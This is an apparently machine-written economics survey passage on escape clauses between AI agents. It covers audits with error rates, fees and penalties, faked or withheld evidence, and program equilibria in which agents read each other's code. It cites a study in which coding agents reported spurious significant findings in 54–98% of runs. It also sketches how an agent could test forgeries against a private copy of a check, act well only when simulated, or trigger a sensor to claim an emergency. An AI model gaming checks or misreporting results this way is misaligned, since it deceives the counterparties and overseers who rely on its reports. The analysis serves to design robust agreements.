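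A small chance of a check is enough to keep applicants honest if they value the grant highly, because they have much to lose by being refused. Applicants who value it little lose almost nothing by being refused, so stopping them from making high claims takes fewer resources with wasted effort than with checks.

Patel and Urgun illustrate this with two applicants. Each values the grant at 1 with probability 19/25, and at each whole number from 2 to 7 with probability 1/25. A check costs 4. Under the rule with both tools, the funder checks about one in 20 winning claims at a value of 5 and one in eight at a value of 7. With checks alone, the funder would treat all values up to 5 alike and check about half of the higher winning claims.

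However, another rule does better in this example than the one Patel and Urgun call optimal, which produces an average value of 2.195 after subtracting wasted effort and checks. The funder could divide applicants into those claiming 1 and those claiming more. It would prefer the higher group, break ties by lottery, and require members of the higher group to waste 0.5 on average. An applicant who values the grant at 1 would raise its chance of winning from 0.38 to 0.88 by joining the higher group, but that gain is worth exactly the effort it would waste. This rule produces 2.238 and requires no checks.

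The simpler rule does better because the hazard rate falls sharply between values of 1 and 2 but rises after that. Hartline and Roughgarden's result for wasted effort applies here too, so it is worth separating the lowest value from the rest but not ranking the others.

Combining wasted effort with checks can still do better than using either alone. If the highest value in the example were 40 instead of 7, the funder could separate applicants into three groups, with values of 1, 2 to 6, and 40. Everyone above the lowest group would waste some effort, and the funder would check about one in eight winning claims in the top group. This produces 4.82, compared with 4.80 for the best rule using only wasted effort and 4.48 for the best using only checks. Patel and Urgun's argument for combining the tools therefore still holds, but the advantage over wasted effort alone is less than 1% here.

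The argument depends on checks being costly and refusal being the only penalty. If checks were free, the funder could check every winner and would not need wasted effort. If liars faced large penalties, rare checks would be enough to deter lying. Patel and Urgun rule out such penalties by letting applicants quit at any time.

A party leaving an agreement usually does not compete with others for permission to leave, and this weakens the case for using both tools. Suppose that the terms must deter everyone whose gain from exit is below θ, that refusal is the only penalty, and that a check costs k. Let m be the probability that a claim escapes a check, and p the effort that a claimant must waste. A liar who would gain almost θ is deterred only if p is at least θm. The cost of each exit is therefore at least

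θm + k(1 − m).

Combining checks with a price costs a weighted average of θ and k, the cost of a check, so using only the cheaper tool always does at least as well. The parties should check every claim and charge nothing if k is less than θ, and set a price of θ and check nobody if k is greater.

That argument assumes that a true claim either always succeeds or always fails. The parties can sometimes do better with a lottery. Suppose that A gains 10 with probability 0.05, 3 with probability 0.02, and otherwise 2, while B loses 4 and a check costs 4. With no checks, the best price is 3, which gives a joint gain of 0.15. Checks alone give 0.10. The parties could instead set a price of 2 and offer A, when its gain is 3, a one-in-three chance of free release after a check. A would be willing to take that chance rather than pay to leave, and the joint gain would be 0.167. As in Halac and Yared's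 more unusual rule, the checks apply to middling claims. B must also be willing to release A in cases where B loses more than A gains.

Patel and Urgun's model applies more directly when only a few parties can leave at once. During a shortage, for example, an electricity grid operator might be able to excuse only one of several data centres from a promise to cut its power use. The data centres would then compete for relief, much as applicants compete for a grant. If their agents could prove at no cost how much each would lose by cutting power, the operator could excuse the one that would lose the most without making any of them waste effort.

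## Models in which evidence can be faked, withheld or manufactured

The audits described so far are always accurate, but real checks sometimes pass a false claim or fail a true one, and a party may tailor its evidence to the check. In the running example, emergencies occur in 5% of periods, and A gains 2 from a false claim. Suppose a check is free but passes 10% of false claims (its false acceptance rate) and fails 5% of true ones (its false rejection rate).

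If A risks nothing by lying, it claims an emergency in every period. Few periods are real emergencies, so two out of three claims that pass the check are false, and the joint gain is 0.095 per period. That is less than half the gain from a deadweight price of 2 with no check.

### How much of the price an imperfect check leaves in place

B could charge a fee, f, for filing a claim and impose a penalty, L, when a claim fails. Let a be the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. A false claim gains A 2 with probability a, always costs f, and costs L with probability 1 − a. A has no reason to lie if

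2a ≤ f + (1 − a)L.

An honest claimant pays f + bL on average. If B uses only a fee, the fee must be 2a = 0.2, which is the old price multiplied by the false acceptance rate. If B uses only a penalty, the penalty must be 0.222, but honest claimants seldom pay it, so they pay only 0.011 on average. The table assumes that nobody receives the fee or penalty.

| Terms | Average payment by an honest claimant | Joint gain per period |
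|---|---|---|
| Price of 2, no check | 2 | 0.2 |
| Check, no fee or penalty | 0 | 0.095 |
| Check, price of 2 only if the claim passes | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Check, fee of 0.2 for every claim | 0.2 | 0.275 |
| Check, penalty of 0.222 if the claim fails | 0.011 | 0.284 |
| Perfect, costless proof | 0 | 0.3 |

If A pays only when its claim passes, the check doesn't help. A liar gains 2 minus the price if its claim passes and loses nothing if it fails, so the price must still be 2 to deter lying, however rarely false claims pass. The check only turns away some honest claimants.

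Once a fee deters false claims, the false acceptance rate matters only because it determines the fee. Raising that rate by one percentage point lowers the pair's payoff by 0.001 per period, while raising the false rejection rate by one point lowers it by 0.003, because A must then perform in some real emergencies. This favours a fairly lenient check combined with a fee.

A penalty costs honest claimants less than a fee whenever true claims are more likely to pass than false ones. But B may be unable to collect the penalty, because an AI agent may have no assets of its own and its owner may abandon it after a claim fails. B can avoid this problem by collecting a fee in advance, or by taking a deposit that it returns if the claim passes, which works like a penalty paid in advance. A deposit is impossible when the only available charge is wasted effort, such as computation, because B cannot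 give the effort back.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, studied capped penalties. A funder awards a prize based on the applicants' claims and learns the truth about the winner only afterwards. It can then take back at most a fraction c of the prize's value to the winner, perhaps because the winner has already enjoyed some of it or a court may take the winner's side.

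No other payments are possible, so the funder must give weak applicants some chance of winning to keep them honest. That chance must be at least 1 − c times the strongest applicant's chance. If the funder can take back 80% of the prize (c = 0.8), the weakest applicant must have at least a fifth of the strongest applicant's chance. In that case, if applicants' values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the winner's value averages at most 0.69, however many people apply. A random draw would average 0.5, and choosing the best of five applicants would average 0.83.

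In the running example, suppose B discovers every false claim afterwards but can recover only 80% of A's gain. A would then keep 0.4 by lying, so a fee of 0.4 is enough to deter it, and the joint gain with that fee is 0.28. Without a fee, B would have to release A in a fifth of ordinary periods to keep A honest, and the pair would do better to ban exit.

A party may also be unsure of its own case, as when an agent detects a fault but doesn't know whether it is serious enough to count as an emergency. *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection* (Khalfan, 2023) considers a funder who cannot use payments and an applicant who has only an estimate of its own merit. Unless it is best to treat all applicants alike, the funder inspects those who report good prospects and gives the others a small chance of funding without inspection. It also turns down some applicants whom inspection shows to be worth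 funding, because accepting them all would encourage others to exaggerate their prospects.

### Trying again until a claim passes

A false acceptance rate of 10% applies to a single attempt. If A can try ten times for free and the results are independent, at least one false claim passes with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A software agent could file ten claims in a second, whereas the effort of filling in forms might deter a person.

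Charging the 0.2 fee for every attempt solves this problem. A liar that keeps filing until it succeeds needs ten attempts on average, so it pays 2, which equals its gain. Honest claimants benefit from retrying because a second attempt usually corrects a false rejection. They pay 0.21 on average, and the joint gain rises from 0.275 to 0.289. A single fee covering ten attempts would have to be 1.30 to offset a liar's expected gain.

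But a fee for each attempt works only if A cannot predict the result. If A can run a copy of the check in private, it can discard forgeries that fail and file one that passes. Its claim is then almost certain to succeed, so the fee must return to nearly 2. B can prevent this by keeping part of the check secret, or by waiting until A has filed and then choosing at random what to inspect.

AI agents already search for favourable results when they analyse data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading coding agents simulated data containing no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a test chosen in advance would produce one only 5% of the time. Picking the best of 15 independent tests would give a rate of about 54%, and picking the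 best of about 76 would give 98%. Choosing an analysis after seeing the data is enough to distort the result, even if the agents did not intend to deceive anyone.

A program, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt, and Gunsilius and colleagues' remedy relies on this. They rerun the agent on parts of the data and measure how much more often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable. In simulations, correcting for this tendency brings the rate of false findings close to 5%. The method requires the agent's way of choosing to be stable. B might similarly rerun A's agent on altered records to see whether it would have claimed an emergency anyway.

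*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a party that runs one public test and can then run more in private and disclose only the results it likes. If everyone knows that it can run at most five more, it can prove that it is hiding nothing by running five uninformative tests and disclosing them all. If others are unsure of the limit, it cannot prove this and may lose credibility. An agent's counterpart would often be unsure of the limit, because it would not know how much computing time the agent had.

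A party is tempted to run hidden tests only if its public result leaves room for improvement. In Dai and colleagues' main example, a party with moderate evidence gets a moderate response, and one with strong evidence gets a better one. A party with a moderate result can gain by secretly running a test that reveals the truth and disclosing the outcome only if it is good. If failing a test proved that a claim was false, a party that failed would not be tempted to try again. Failing the check in the running example does not prove this, because 5% of true claims fail it.

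### Forgeries that cost something

A may alter what the check measures instead of relying on luck. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied cases in which the claims a party can make depend on the truth. Suppose a depot hit by a storm can show photographs of the damage and the electricity company's record of a power cut, while a depot that has only lost power can show the record. A depot with nothing wrong can fake the photographs but not the record. An agreement meant to excuse both storms and power cuts should then accept only the record, even from a depot whose main trouble is the storm. If it accepted photographs from depots claiming storm damage, the depot with nothing wrong would also get relief.

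Economists often rely on the revelation principle, which holds that if some set of rules can achieve a result, so can rules under which everyone reports their situation truthfully. The principle fails for the depots, because an agreement that accepted truthful reports of storms would also have to accept false ones. Green and Laffont identified the conditions under which it still holds. Strausz restores it in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* by treating the evidence a party shows as part of the outcome.

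*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) extends Green and Laffont's approach to tests that liars pass only some of the time. In its model of a seller who checks buyers' claims, the best terms change gradually as the checks improve from useless to perfect. The fee of 2a also changes gradually, falling from 2 to 0 as the false acceptance rate falls.

Ball and Kattwinkel also assume that anyone can fail a test on purpose, so passing can prove that a party has an ability, but failing cannot prove that it lacks one. They cite Myerson's example, in which a good pianist can pretend to be a bad one but not vice versa. An agent that claims a fault has left it unable to do a task therefore cannot prove this by trying the task and failing.

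In *Test Design under Falsification* (2022), Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that anyone can fake evidence, but that a fake costs more the further it is from the truth. Their leading example is a carmaker that fits vehicles with software to reduce emissions only during regulatory tests. They find that the best test sets a stricter standard than the one the regulator cares about, and that honest parties should exaggerate to meet it.

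One of their illustrations can be read as an escape clause. Suppose a hardship's severity is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 2, and B wants to release A only if it is above 0. Release is worth 1 to A, and exaggerating the severity by d costs A 2d/(1 + d). If B required a measured severity of 0, A would exaggerate to reach it whenever the true severity was between −1 and 0. B should require 1 instead. Exaggerating from 0 to 1 costs A exactly what release is worth, so A exaggerates only when the true severity is between 0 and 1, and in those cases B wants to release A anyway.

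B makes the right decision every time, but parties with real hardship bear the cost of exaggerating, which averages 31% of the value of release across all those that deserve it. This cost is a deadweight price on leaving, even though the agreement doesn't include one.

When faking costs less, B cannot set the standard high enough. If exaggeration costs 1.3d/(1 + d), B must require the maximum severity of 2. Even then, B must give a party just below 0 a 13% chance of release, because otherwise that party would fake the maximum. If exaggeration costs d/(1 + d), even parties that deserve release get it only 80% of the time. If faking costs nothing, B learns nothing from the test.

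Detecting falsification therefore helps most when faking is easy. If B can see how far A has altered its evidence, B can discount it accordingly. Perez-Richet and Skreta conclude that when faking takes no effort, B can learn something only by detecting it. If an AI agent can fabricate a document with almost no effort, a record of where the document came from would be more useful than a stricter standard for what it must show.

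Testing more intensively may not help either. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who tests a worker on probation but cannot commit to what it will do later. A bad worker can manipulate the evidence, though doing so lowers the worker's payoff. The employer must keep manipulation unattractive, which limits how much it can try to learn at any one time.

### Evidence that a party keeps back

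A party that cannot fake evidence can still withhold it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, explained why it may gain nothing by withholding. Suppose that B grants relief in proportion to how severe it believes A's hardship to be, and that A can prove the severity for free. If A's hardship is the worst possible, A will prove it. B can then infer from silence that the hardship is milder, so A will also want to prove the next worst hardship, and so on until B can take silence to mean no hardship at all. Economists call this argument unravelling.

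Milgrom describes a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misstate them. The salesman discloses everything if communication is free and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that this result fails if investors cannot tell whether a company's managers have anything to disclose. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

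Suppose that severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that one party in ten has no usable record of it. In equilibrium, parties whose records show a severity below 24 stay silent, and B grants every silent party relief of 24, the average severity among them. A party with a severity of 90 but no record also gets 24. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) adds penalties for withholding. The penalties can be applied fairly only if someone can later establish that the party had a record.

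A price on leaving is useful here because a party can pay it even when it has no evidence. Suppose that in the running example A can prove 80% of its emergencies, perfectly and at no cost, but has no evidence of the rest. The joint gain is 0.2 with a price alone and 0.24 if B releases A only on proof. If B also lets A leave without proof at a deadweight price of 2, the joint gain rises to 0.28. A pays in the emergencies it cannot prove and never in ordinary times, so the option does not encourage abuse.

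An agreement could instead require A to keep a continuous, numbered log. B could then see any gap and assume the worst about it, as Milgrom's buyer does. But a power cut or a flood may both stop A from performing and destroy its log, so this rule would be hardest on some of the agents with real emergencies.

Evidence also needs a date. Without one, a delivery drone could save a genuine record of high wind and present it on a calm day to avoid flying. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) models a party that can mislead others about the age of its evidence by choosing when to disclose it. Under some conditions, the party delays disclosing even good evidence. Its audience knows this, so it may not fully believe good evidence when it appears.

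Unravelling also depends on B responding to every small difference in severity, whereas many escape clauses offer only release or refusal. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that, under such a clause, a party with a strong case may be content to look like one with a weaker case, as long as both succeed.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2026), by Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, gives an example that shows how much vague proof can matter. Put in terms of hardship, suppose that severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that B will release A if B expects the severity to be at least 75. If every party above 50 proves only that it is above 50, their average severity is 75, so B releases them all. That is twice as many as B would release if it knew each party's severity. Parties above 75 gain nothing by being more precise, since they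 are released either way. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, and B can insist on it by stating in the agreement how precisely A must prove its hardship.

### Real hardship that a party brings on itself

Even a perfect check with full disclosure proves only that an emergency happened, and A may have caused it. Suppose A's gain from suspending its obligation is the cost of performing that it avoids, which is 2 in an ordinary period and 10 in an emergency. Performance is worth 4 to B. If A is released without charge whenever it proves an emergency, A's cost is 2 in an ordinary period and zero in an emergency, so an emergency makes A better off.

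If A can cause a real emergency without losing anything, perhaps by running down its own battery, it will do so in every period. Every claim is then true and passes the check, but the joint gain is −1.6 per period, the same as if A could leave freely without proof. A price of 2 removes the incentive, because A then loses as much by leaving as by performing. If A loses an amount m by causing an emergency, a price of 2 − m is enough.

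A party can also bring on hardship by neglect. Suppose A can spend 0.1 per period on maintenance, which lowers the probability of an emergency from 25% to 5%. Neglect saves A 0.1 and gives it an excuse not to perform in an extra 20% of periods. If A must pay p each time it leaves, maintenance is worthwhile for A when 0.2(p − 2) is at least 0.1, so p must be at least 2.5.

An ordinary period is worth 2 to the pair, which is the value of performance to B minus its cost to A, and a period in which B releases A is worth 0. The table shows the pair's average payoff after subtracting maintenance and any deadweight price, assuming A cannot deliberately cause an emergency.

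| Terms of release in an emergency | Does A do maintenance? | Pair's average payoff per period |
|---|---|---|
| Free, on proof of the emergency | No | 1.5 |
| Deadweight price of 2.5 | Yes | 1.675 |
| Deadweight price of 2.5, but only for breakdowns | Yes | 1.775 |
| Payment of 2.5 to B | Yes | 1.8 |
| Free, on proof of the emergency and of maintenance | Yes | 1.8 |

In the row for breakdowns, regional power cuts are assumed to account for four of the five percentage points of risk that remain with maintenance. Maintenance cannot prevent them, so B learns nothing about A's care from a power cut and has no reason to charge A for leaving because of one. Milgrom discusses a similar problem, in which an employer sees a venture's profit but not how hard the agent worked. The best pay scheme depends on how much more likely a given profit is when the agent works harder. By the same reasoning, the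 price of release should be highest for the kinds of emergency that neglect makes much more likely.

*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) also studies parties that can change their real attributes at a cost, instead of only faking them. Such changes can be useful, as when a student learns the material to pass an exam. But a party that makes itself vulnerable to qualify for relief creates a new loss.

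The previous section's example of data centres shows how this can become a contest. Suppose the grid operator has to cut power to one of two data centres, and inspects both perfectly before excusing the one that would lose more. Each would lose 2 from a power cut, so the operator chooses at random and each loses 1 on average. One of them could spend 0.5 to schedule work that it cannot interrupt, so that a power cut would make it lose 10. The operator would then always excuse that data centre, which would lose only the 0.5 it spent, while the other would lose 2 in every shortage. Copying its rival would leave the other worse off, with a 50% chance of losing 10.

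The data centre that makes itself vulnerable first gains the advantage, and the tactic works because inspection is accurate. If the operator could not see the scheduled work, the data centre would have no reason to schedule it.

The owner of an AI agent could gain the same advantage by choosing what the agent wants. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) distinguishes a party's needs, which it can misstate for free, from evidence such as a disability certificate, which is costly to falsify. A counterpart that can read an agent's code can check the agent's needs too, and confirm that it is telling the truth when it says it values release at 10. But the owner may lose only 2 when the agent performs, and may have chosen the higher figure because it wins concessions.

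An owner does not bear a loss that exists only in its agent's objectives, so it no longer faces the risk that restrained the second data centre. Every owner can give its agent extreme needs, and inspecting those needs no longer shows who would really lose most. One defence is to measure hardship by the owner's costs or by market prices, much as UNIDROIT disregards a party's own opinion of what performance is worth. Another is to put a price on release, but the owner must bear it. An owner who gains 2 from each release will not build an agent that pays 3 of the owner's money for it. If release instead requires an hour's delay that matters only to the agent, the owner loses nothing, and an agent built to value release at 10 may accept the delay every time.

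## Models of programs that read one another and disclose on conditions

The checks described so far test only A's claim, not the rest of its conduct. If two programs can read each other before acting, each can decide whether to keep the agreement based on what the other would do, so a party that submits a cheating program loses its partner's cooperation.

So far in the running example, B has had nothing to withhold. Suppose B also has an obligation, and performing it raises A's payoff by 3 and lowers B's by 1. As before, emergencies occur in 5% of periods, and A's performance is worth 4 to B. A still gains 2 by suspending its own obligation in an ordinary period and 10 in an emergency. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

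| Who performs | Ordinary period | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only B | 5, −1 | 13, −1 |
| Only A | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Neither | 2, 0 | 10, 0 |

An ordinary period is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in an emergency the pair does best if A suspends and B carries on. If A had a free escape clause and used it only in emergencies, A would get 3 in ordinary periods and 13 in emergencies, and B would get 2.8 on average.

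### From matching copies to a general theorem

Tennenholtz's copy-matching program would secure performance by both parties in an ordinary period. Tennenholtz also proves that, in games without private information, any result the players can reach is a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least its floor, which is the most it can secure when the others do their worst. All players submit the same text, which lists an agreed strategy for each of them and a punishment for anyone whose program differs. The harshest punishment holds a player to its floor. Here the worst B can do is stop performing, so A's floor is 2 in an ordinary period and 10 in an emergency. B's floor is 0.

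Economists call such results folk theorems, because game theorists knew the original one, about repeated games, before anyone published it. In repeated games, the threat of future punishment deters players from deviating, whereas programs that read each other can punish a deviation within a single round.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) deals with promises that contradict each other. If two retailers both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper avoids this by having each commitment respond to the other party's commitment rather than to the resulting action. A retailer's advertisement must then specify a price for every advertisement that its rival might place.

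Their theorem for two players also covers results that need a shared lottery. In one of their games, two players who both fight get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. If the players randomize independently, the best equal result is an average of 3.125 each, but a shared lottery that picks which one fights raises the average to 5 each. To run the lottery, each side submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the result is the fractional part of the sum. Neither side can bias it as long as the other chooses at random. A and B could use the same method to choose which claims to check.

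### Programs that cooperate without being identical

Matching program texts is an unreliable way to decide whether to cooperate. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) objects that the programs in these theorems cooperate only with the exact programs in the equilibrium, so the theory is not robust to new contracts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that, under such a test, a C++ program would not cooperate with a Python program even if both followed the same rule.

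One reply is to have the program search for a proof instead of comparing texts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) took this approach, using the logic of provability. The program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it refuses. When such a program meets its own copy, the reasoning looks circular, since each cooperates only after proving that the other will.

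Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If S had a proof, each copy would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the argument to programs with limited proof search, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that different proof-based programs cooperate with one another.

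Two proof-based programs can still get a lopsided result if they act differently when they find no proof. Suppose one refuses unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, while the other cooperates unless it can prove that the first will refuse. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the first always exploits the second, however long they search for proofs. Swapping "cooperate" and "refuse" throughout turns each program into the other without changing the length of any proof, so the two must act differently. Since the first never cooperates with a program that refuses, it must refuse while the second cooperates.

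Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. Running one is easier. The program in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move.

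Without the unconditional cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With ε at 5%, the chain of simulations ends after an average of 20 runs. A program that always suspended A's obligation would gain little from the small chance of unconditional cooperation. In an ordinary period, it would get 5 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, which averages less than the 3 from performing if ε is below one third.

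The method has two problems with three or more parties. Each program simulates at least two others, each of which does the same, and if ε is small the number of simulations grows without end. If a program instead simulates only one of the others, chosen at random, it cannot always determine whom to punish, because a party that appears to be breaking the agreement may itself be punishing a third. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems with a shared random sequence that limits how deep all the simulations go. They prove a folk theorem for this case and show that without shared randomness, simulation cannot achieve every result in Tennenholtz's theorem.

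### The condition that proof removes

Private information does little harm when the parties want the same thing. Kalai and colleagues imagine two people who must dig up a treasure together. It is buried in one of three places, and each person knows only whether it is where they live. Each can signal what they know by choosing either a stubborn commitment or a flexible one, and they always meet at the treasure. But a party that would profit from a false emergency has an incentive to choose the misleading signal.

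*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) covers games in which players can make conditional commitments and each player knows its own type but cannot prove it. The possible equilibrium payoffs in these games are exactly those that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible.

A payoff is feasible if some joint plan of action produces it, where the plan may depend on everyone's types and on a shared lottery. For the other two conditions, let x(t) be what a player of type t expects under the plan, and let u be its payoff from given actions. The plan is interim individually rational if the other players have a punishment that satisfies, for every type t,

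x(t) ≥ maxₐ E[u(t, a, punishment)],

where a is the player's own action. The plan is incentive compatible if, for every pair of types t and s,

x(t) ≥ E[u(t, plan for s)],

so that no type gains by claiming to be another.

The free escape clause in the example is feasible and gives both parties at least their floors. It is not incentive compatible, because in an ordinary period A gets 5 by claiming an emergency and 3 by being honest. A deadweight price of 2 removes the incentive to lie, since a false claim then gives A 3, the same as honesty. A true claim gives A 11, which is above its floor of 10. If the price were more than 3, A would rather abandon the agreement in an emergency than pay.

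The parties could also create a price without burning anything. If B skipped its own performance two out of every three times A claimed an emergency, A would lose an average of 2 per claim and B would save an average of two thirds of its cost of 1. The joint gain over an agreement that A never suspends would be 0.233 per period, compared with 0.2 under the deadweight price.

Players may still need an incentive to be honest when a game is repeated. *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation* (Forges and Salomon, 2014) studies infinitely repeated games in which players keep the same type throughout and weigh future and present payoffs equally. If each player knows its own payoffs, and the others can punish it as harshly as possible without knowing its type, every equilibrium payoff still meets Forges's three conditions. Some of these games have no equilibrium.

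DiGiovanni and Clifton also let each party disclose its type truthfully and make that disclosure depend on the other parties' commitments. The equilibrium payoffs then no longer have to be incentive compatible, and are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational.

Their proof gives every party the same kind of device. It discloses its owner's type only to parties that have submitted the agreed devices. If all the devices are as agreed, it carries out its part of the plan for the true types, and otherwise it punishes the party that deviated. A party that submits the agreed device cannot lie about its type, because the plan uses its true type. If it submits a different device, the punishment holds it to its floor. The plan already gives it at least that much, so it cannot gain by switching. Conversely, no equilibrium can leave a party below its floor, since that party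 could switch to something better. The punishing parties share their types with one another but not with the party they punish, which might otherwise use that knowledge to lessen the punishment.

With provable types, the free clause is therefore an equilibrium. If A submits a different device, B stops performing, and A gets 2 instead of 3 in an ordinary period or 10 instead of 13 in an emergency. If B submits a different device, it gets 0 instead of 2.8. The table compares the two theorems when exit in an emergency carries a deadweight price.

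| Can A prove its type? | Prices possible in equilibrium | Joint gain per period at the lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| No (Forges) | 2 to 3 | 0.2 |
| Yes (DiGiovanni and Clifton) | 0 to 3 | 0.3 |

Neither theorem supports a promise never to suspend, because A would get only 3 by staying in an emergency and could get 10 by leaving. This depends on both theorems' assumption that the parties already know their types when they commit. If A had to fix its program before knowing whether an emergency would occur, it would accept a rigid promise, because that is worth 3 on average, compared with 2.4 with no agreement.

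### A program that discloses on conditions

The devices in that proof recognise only exact copies. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that evaluates other programs by their output, extending Oesterheld's method to settings with private information. The program has one routine for choosing an action and another for deciding whether to disclose.

To choose an action, B's program first runs A's disclosure routine. If A would not disclose its type, B's program punishes A. Otherwise, B's program runs A's action routine and keeps the agreement only if A's action is the agreed one for A's type. To decide whether to disclose, a program runs both of the other program's routines. It discloses if the other would also disclose and act as agreed. With more than two parties, a program also discloses its type to those who are punishing a cheat, because they may need to know it.

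These routines call each other, so they need a way to stop. At each level of simulation, all the programs receive the same random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below ε, they can skip some of the checks and either disclose or cooperate. Two such numbers in a row end the chain of simulations. The programs do not receive their depth in the chain, because a program with that information could behave well in simulations and cheat when its action counted.

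A cheat can escape punishment only if at least one of the first two random numbers is below ε, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)². DiGiovanni and Clifton state that no party can gain more than

δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by switching programs, where ū is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, δ is about 2% of that payoff, and if ε is 10%, it is 23%. A small ε makes the program safer but slower. The chain is about 110 levels deep on average with ε at 10%, and about 10,000 with ε at 1%. Each call can also trigger several more, so the programs would have to store and reuse their answers.

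For A, the bound is far too pessimistic. In an ordinary period, a cheat gets 5 if it escapes punishment and 2 if it does not, so it does worse than it would by complying as long as ε is below 18%.

The bound fails for B. Suppose B submits a program that simulates A's and performs only if A performs. Both still perform in ordinary periods. In an emergency, B saves its cost of 1 by stopping, and A can punish it only by suspending, which A is doing anyway. B's average payoff rises by 0.05, from 2.8 to 2.85, no matter how small ε is. With ε at 0.1%, the formula would allow a gain of only 0.026.

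The theorem needs a stronger assumption than the one it states. Interim individual rationality ensures only that B does better than its floor on average, and here B does worse than its floor whenever A has an emergency. The copy-matching devices do not have this weakness, because A would refuse to perform even in an ordinary period if B's device did not match. A program that judges by output tests B's promise to carry on through A's emergency only during the emergency, when A has nothing left to withhold. It could restore the deterrent by also simulating what B would do if A had an emergency.

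### Proof that exposes a weakness

In the running example, A would gladly prove an emergency to anyone, so it doesn't need to attach conditions to its disclosure. Conditions become useful when the proof also reveals something the other side could exploit. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) analyses a dispute between two countries over territory.

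Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war would cost each country 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is less than 60% likely, it offers only 0.2, which a weak Country 2 accepts. A strong one expects 0.5 from fighting, so it goes to war.

Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. Country 1 would then offer 0.5, but the inspectors would also find a weak point in Country 2's defences, and Country 1 would attack it. A strong Country 2 therefore prefers war to inspection. Conditional disclosure lets it admit inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to offering 0.6 and not attacking. Country 2 then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and Country 1 gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. Forges's theorem rules out this settlement, because a weak Country 2, which would receive 0.3, would gain by claiming to be strong.

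An AI agent could face the same choice if the records that prove an emergency also showed how close its owner was to bankruptcy. Suppose B could use those records to take an amount y from A. In an emergency, A gets 13 − y by proving its case and 10 by walking away, so it offers proof only if y is below 3. If the agreement also lets A leave without proof at a deadweight price of 2, A will pay whenever y is above 2. A price can therefore be useful even when proof is perfect, because it lets a party leave without disclosing its records. Conditional disclosure removes this reason for a price only if B's commitment also binds the person or firm B acts for, who may remember what the records showed.

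The case would be simpler if Country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. It would then do so unconditionally, and Country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness, by the unravelling argument described earlier.

The 2022 paper also includes a contest in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and each bids half the square of that value. Their bids total a third on average, which is half the winner's average value for the prize. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher value could win with a token bid while the other bid nothing. If the bids were wasted effort, as they could be for data centres competing to be excused from a power cut, conditional disclosure would save almost all of that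 effort.

Peters and Szentes's contracts also disclose types, but to everyone. DiGiovanni and Clifton reply that this leaves a party that punishes another open to exploitation, so these contracts can achieve fewer results than even Forges's.

Sharing source code may reveal private information before the conditions for disclosing it are met. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from the code that holds its private information. Alternatively, agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other's full code and report only the agreed actions and disclosures. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else.

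### What reading the code leaves unproved

DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that a party can withhold its type but never misstate it. Reading an agent's code can justify this assumption for facts the code contains, such as how the agent values different outcomes, but not for facts the program receives as input, such as the disk failure mentioned earlier. For example, if A's program suspends whenever a sensor reports high water, A's owner can trigger a suspension by pouring water over the sensor.

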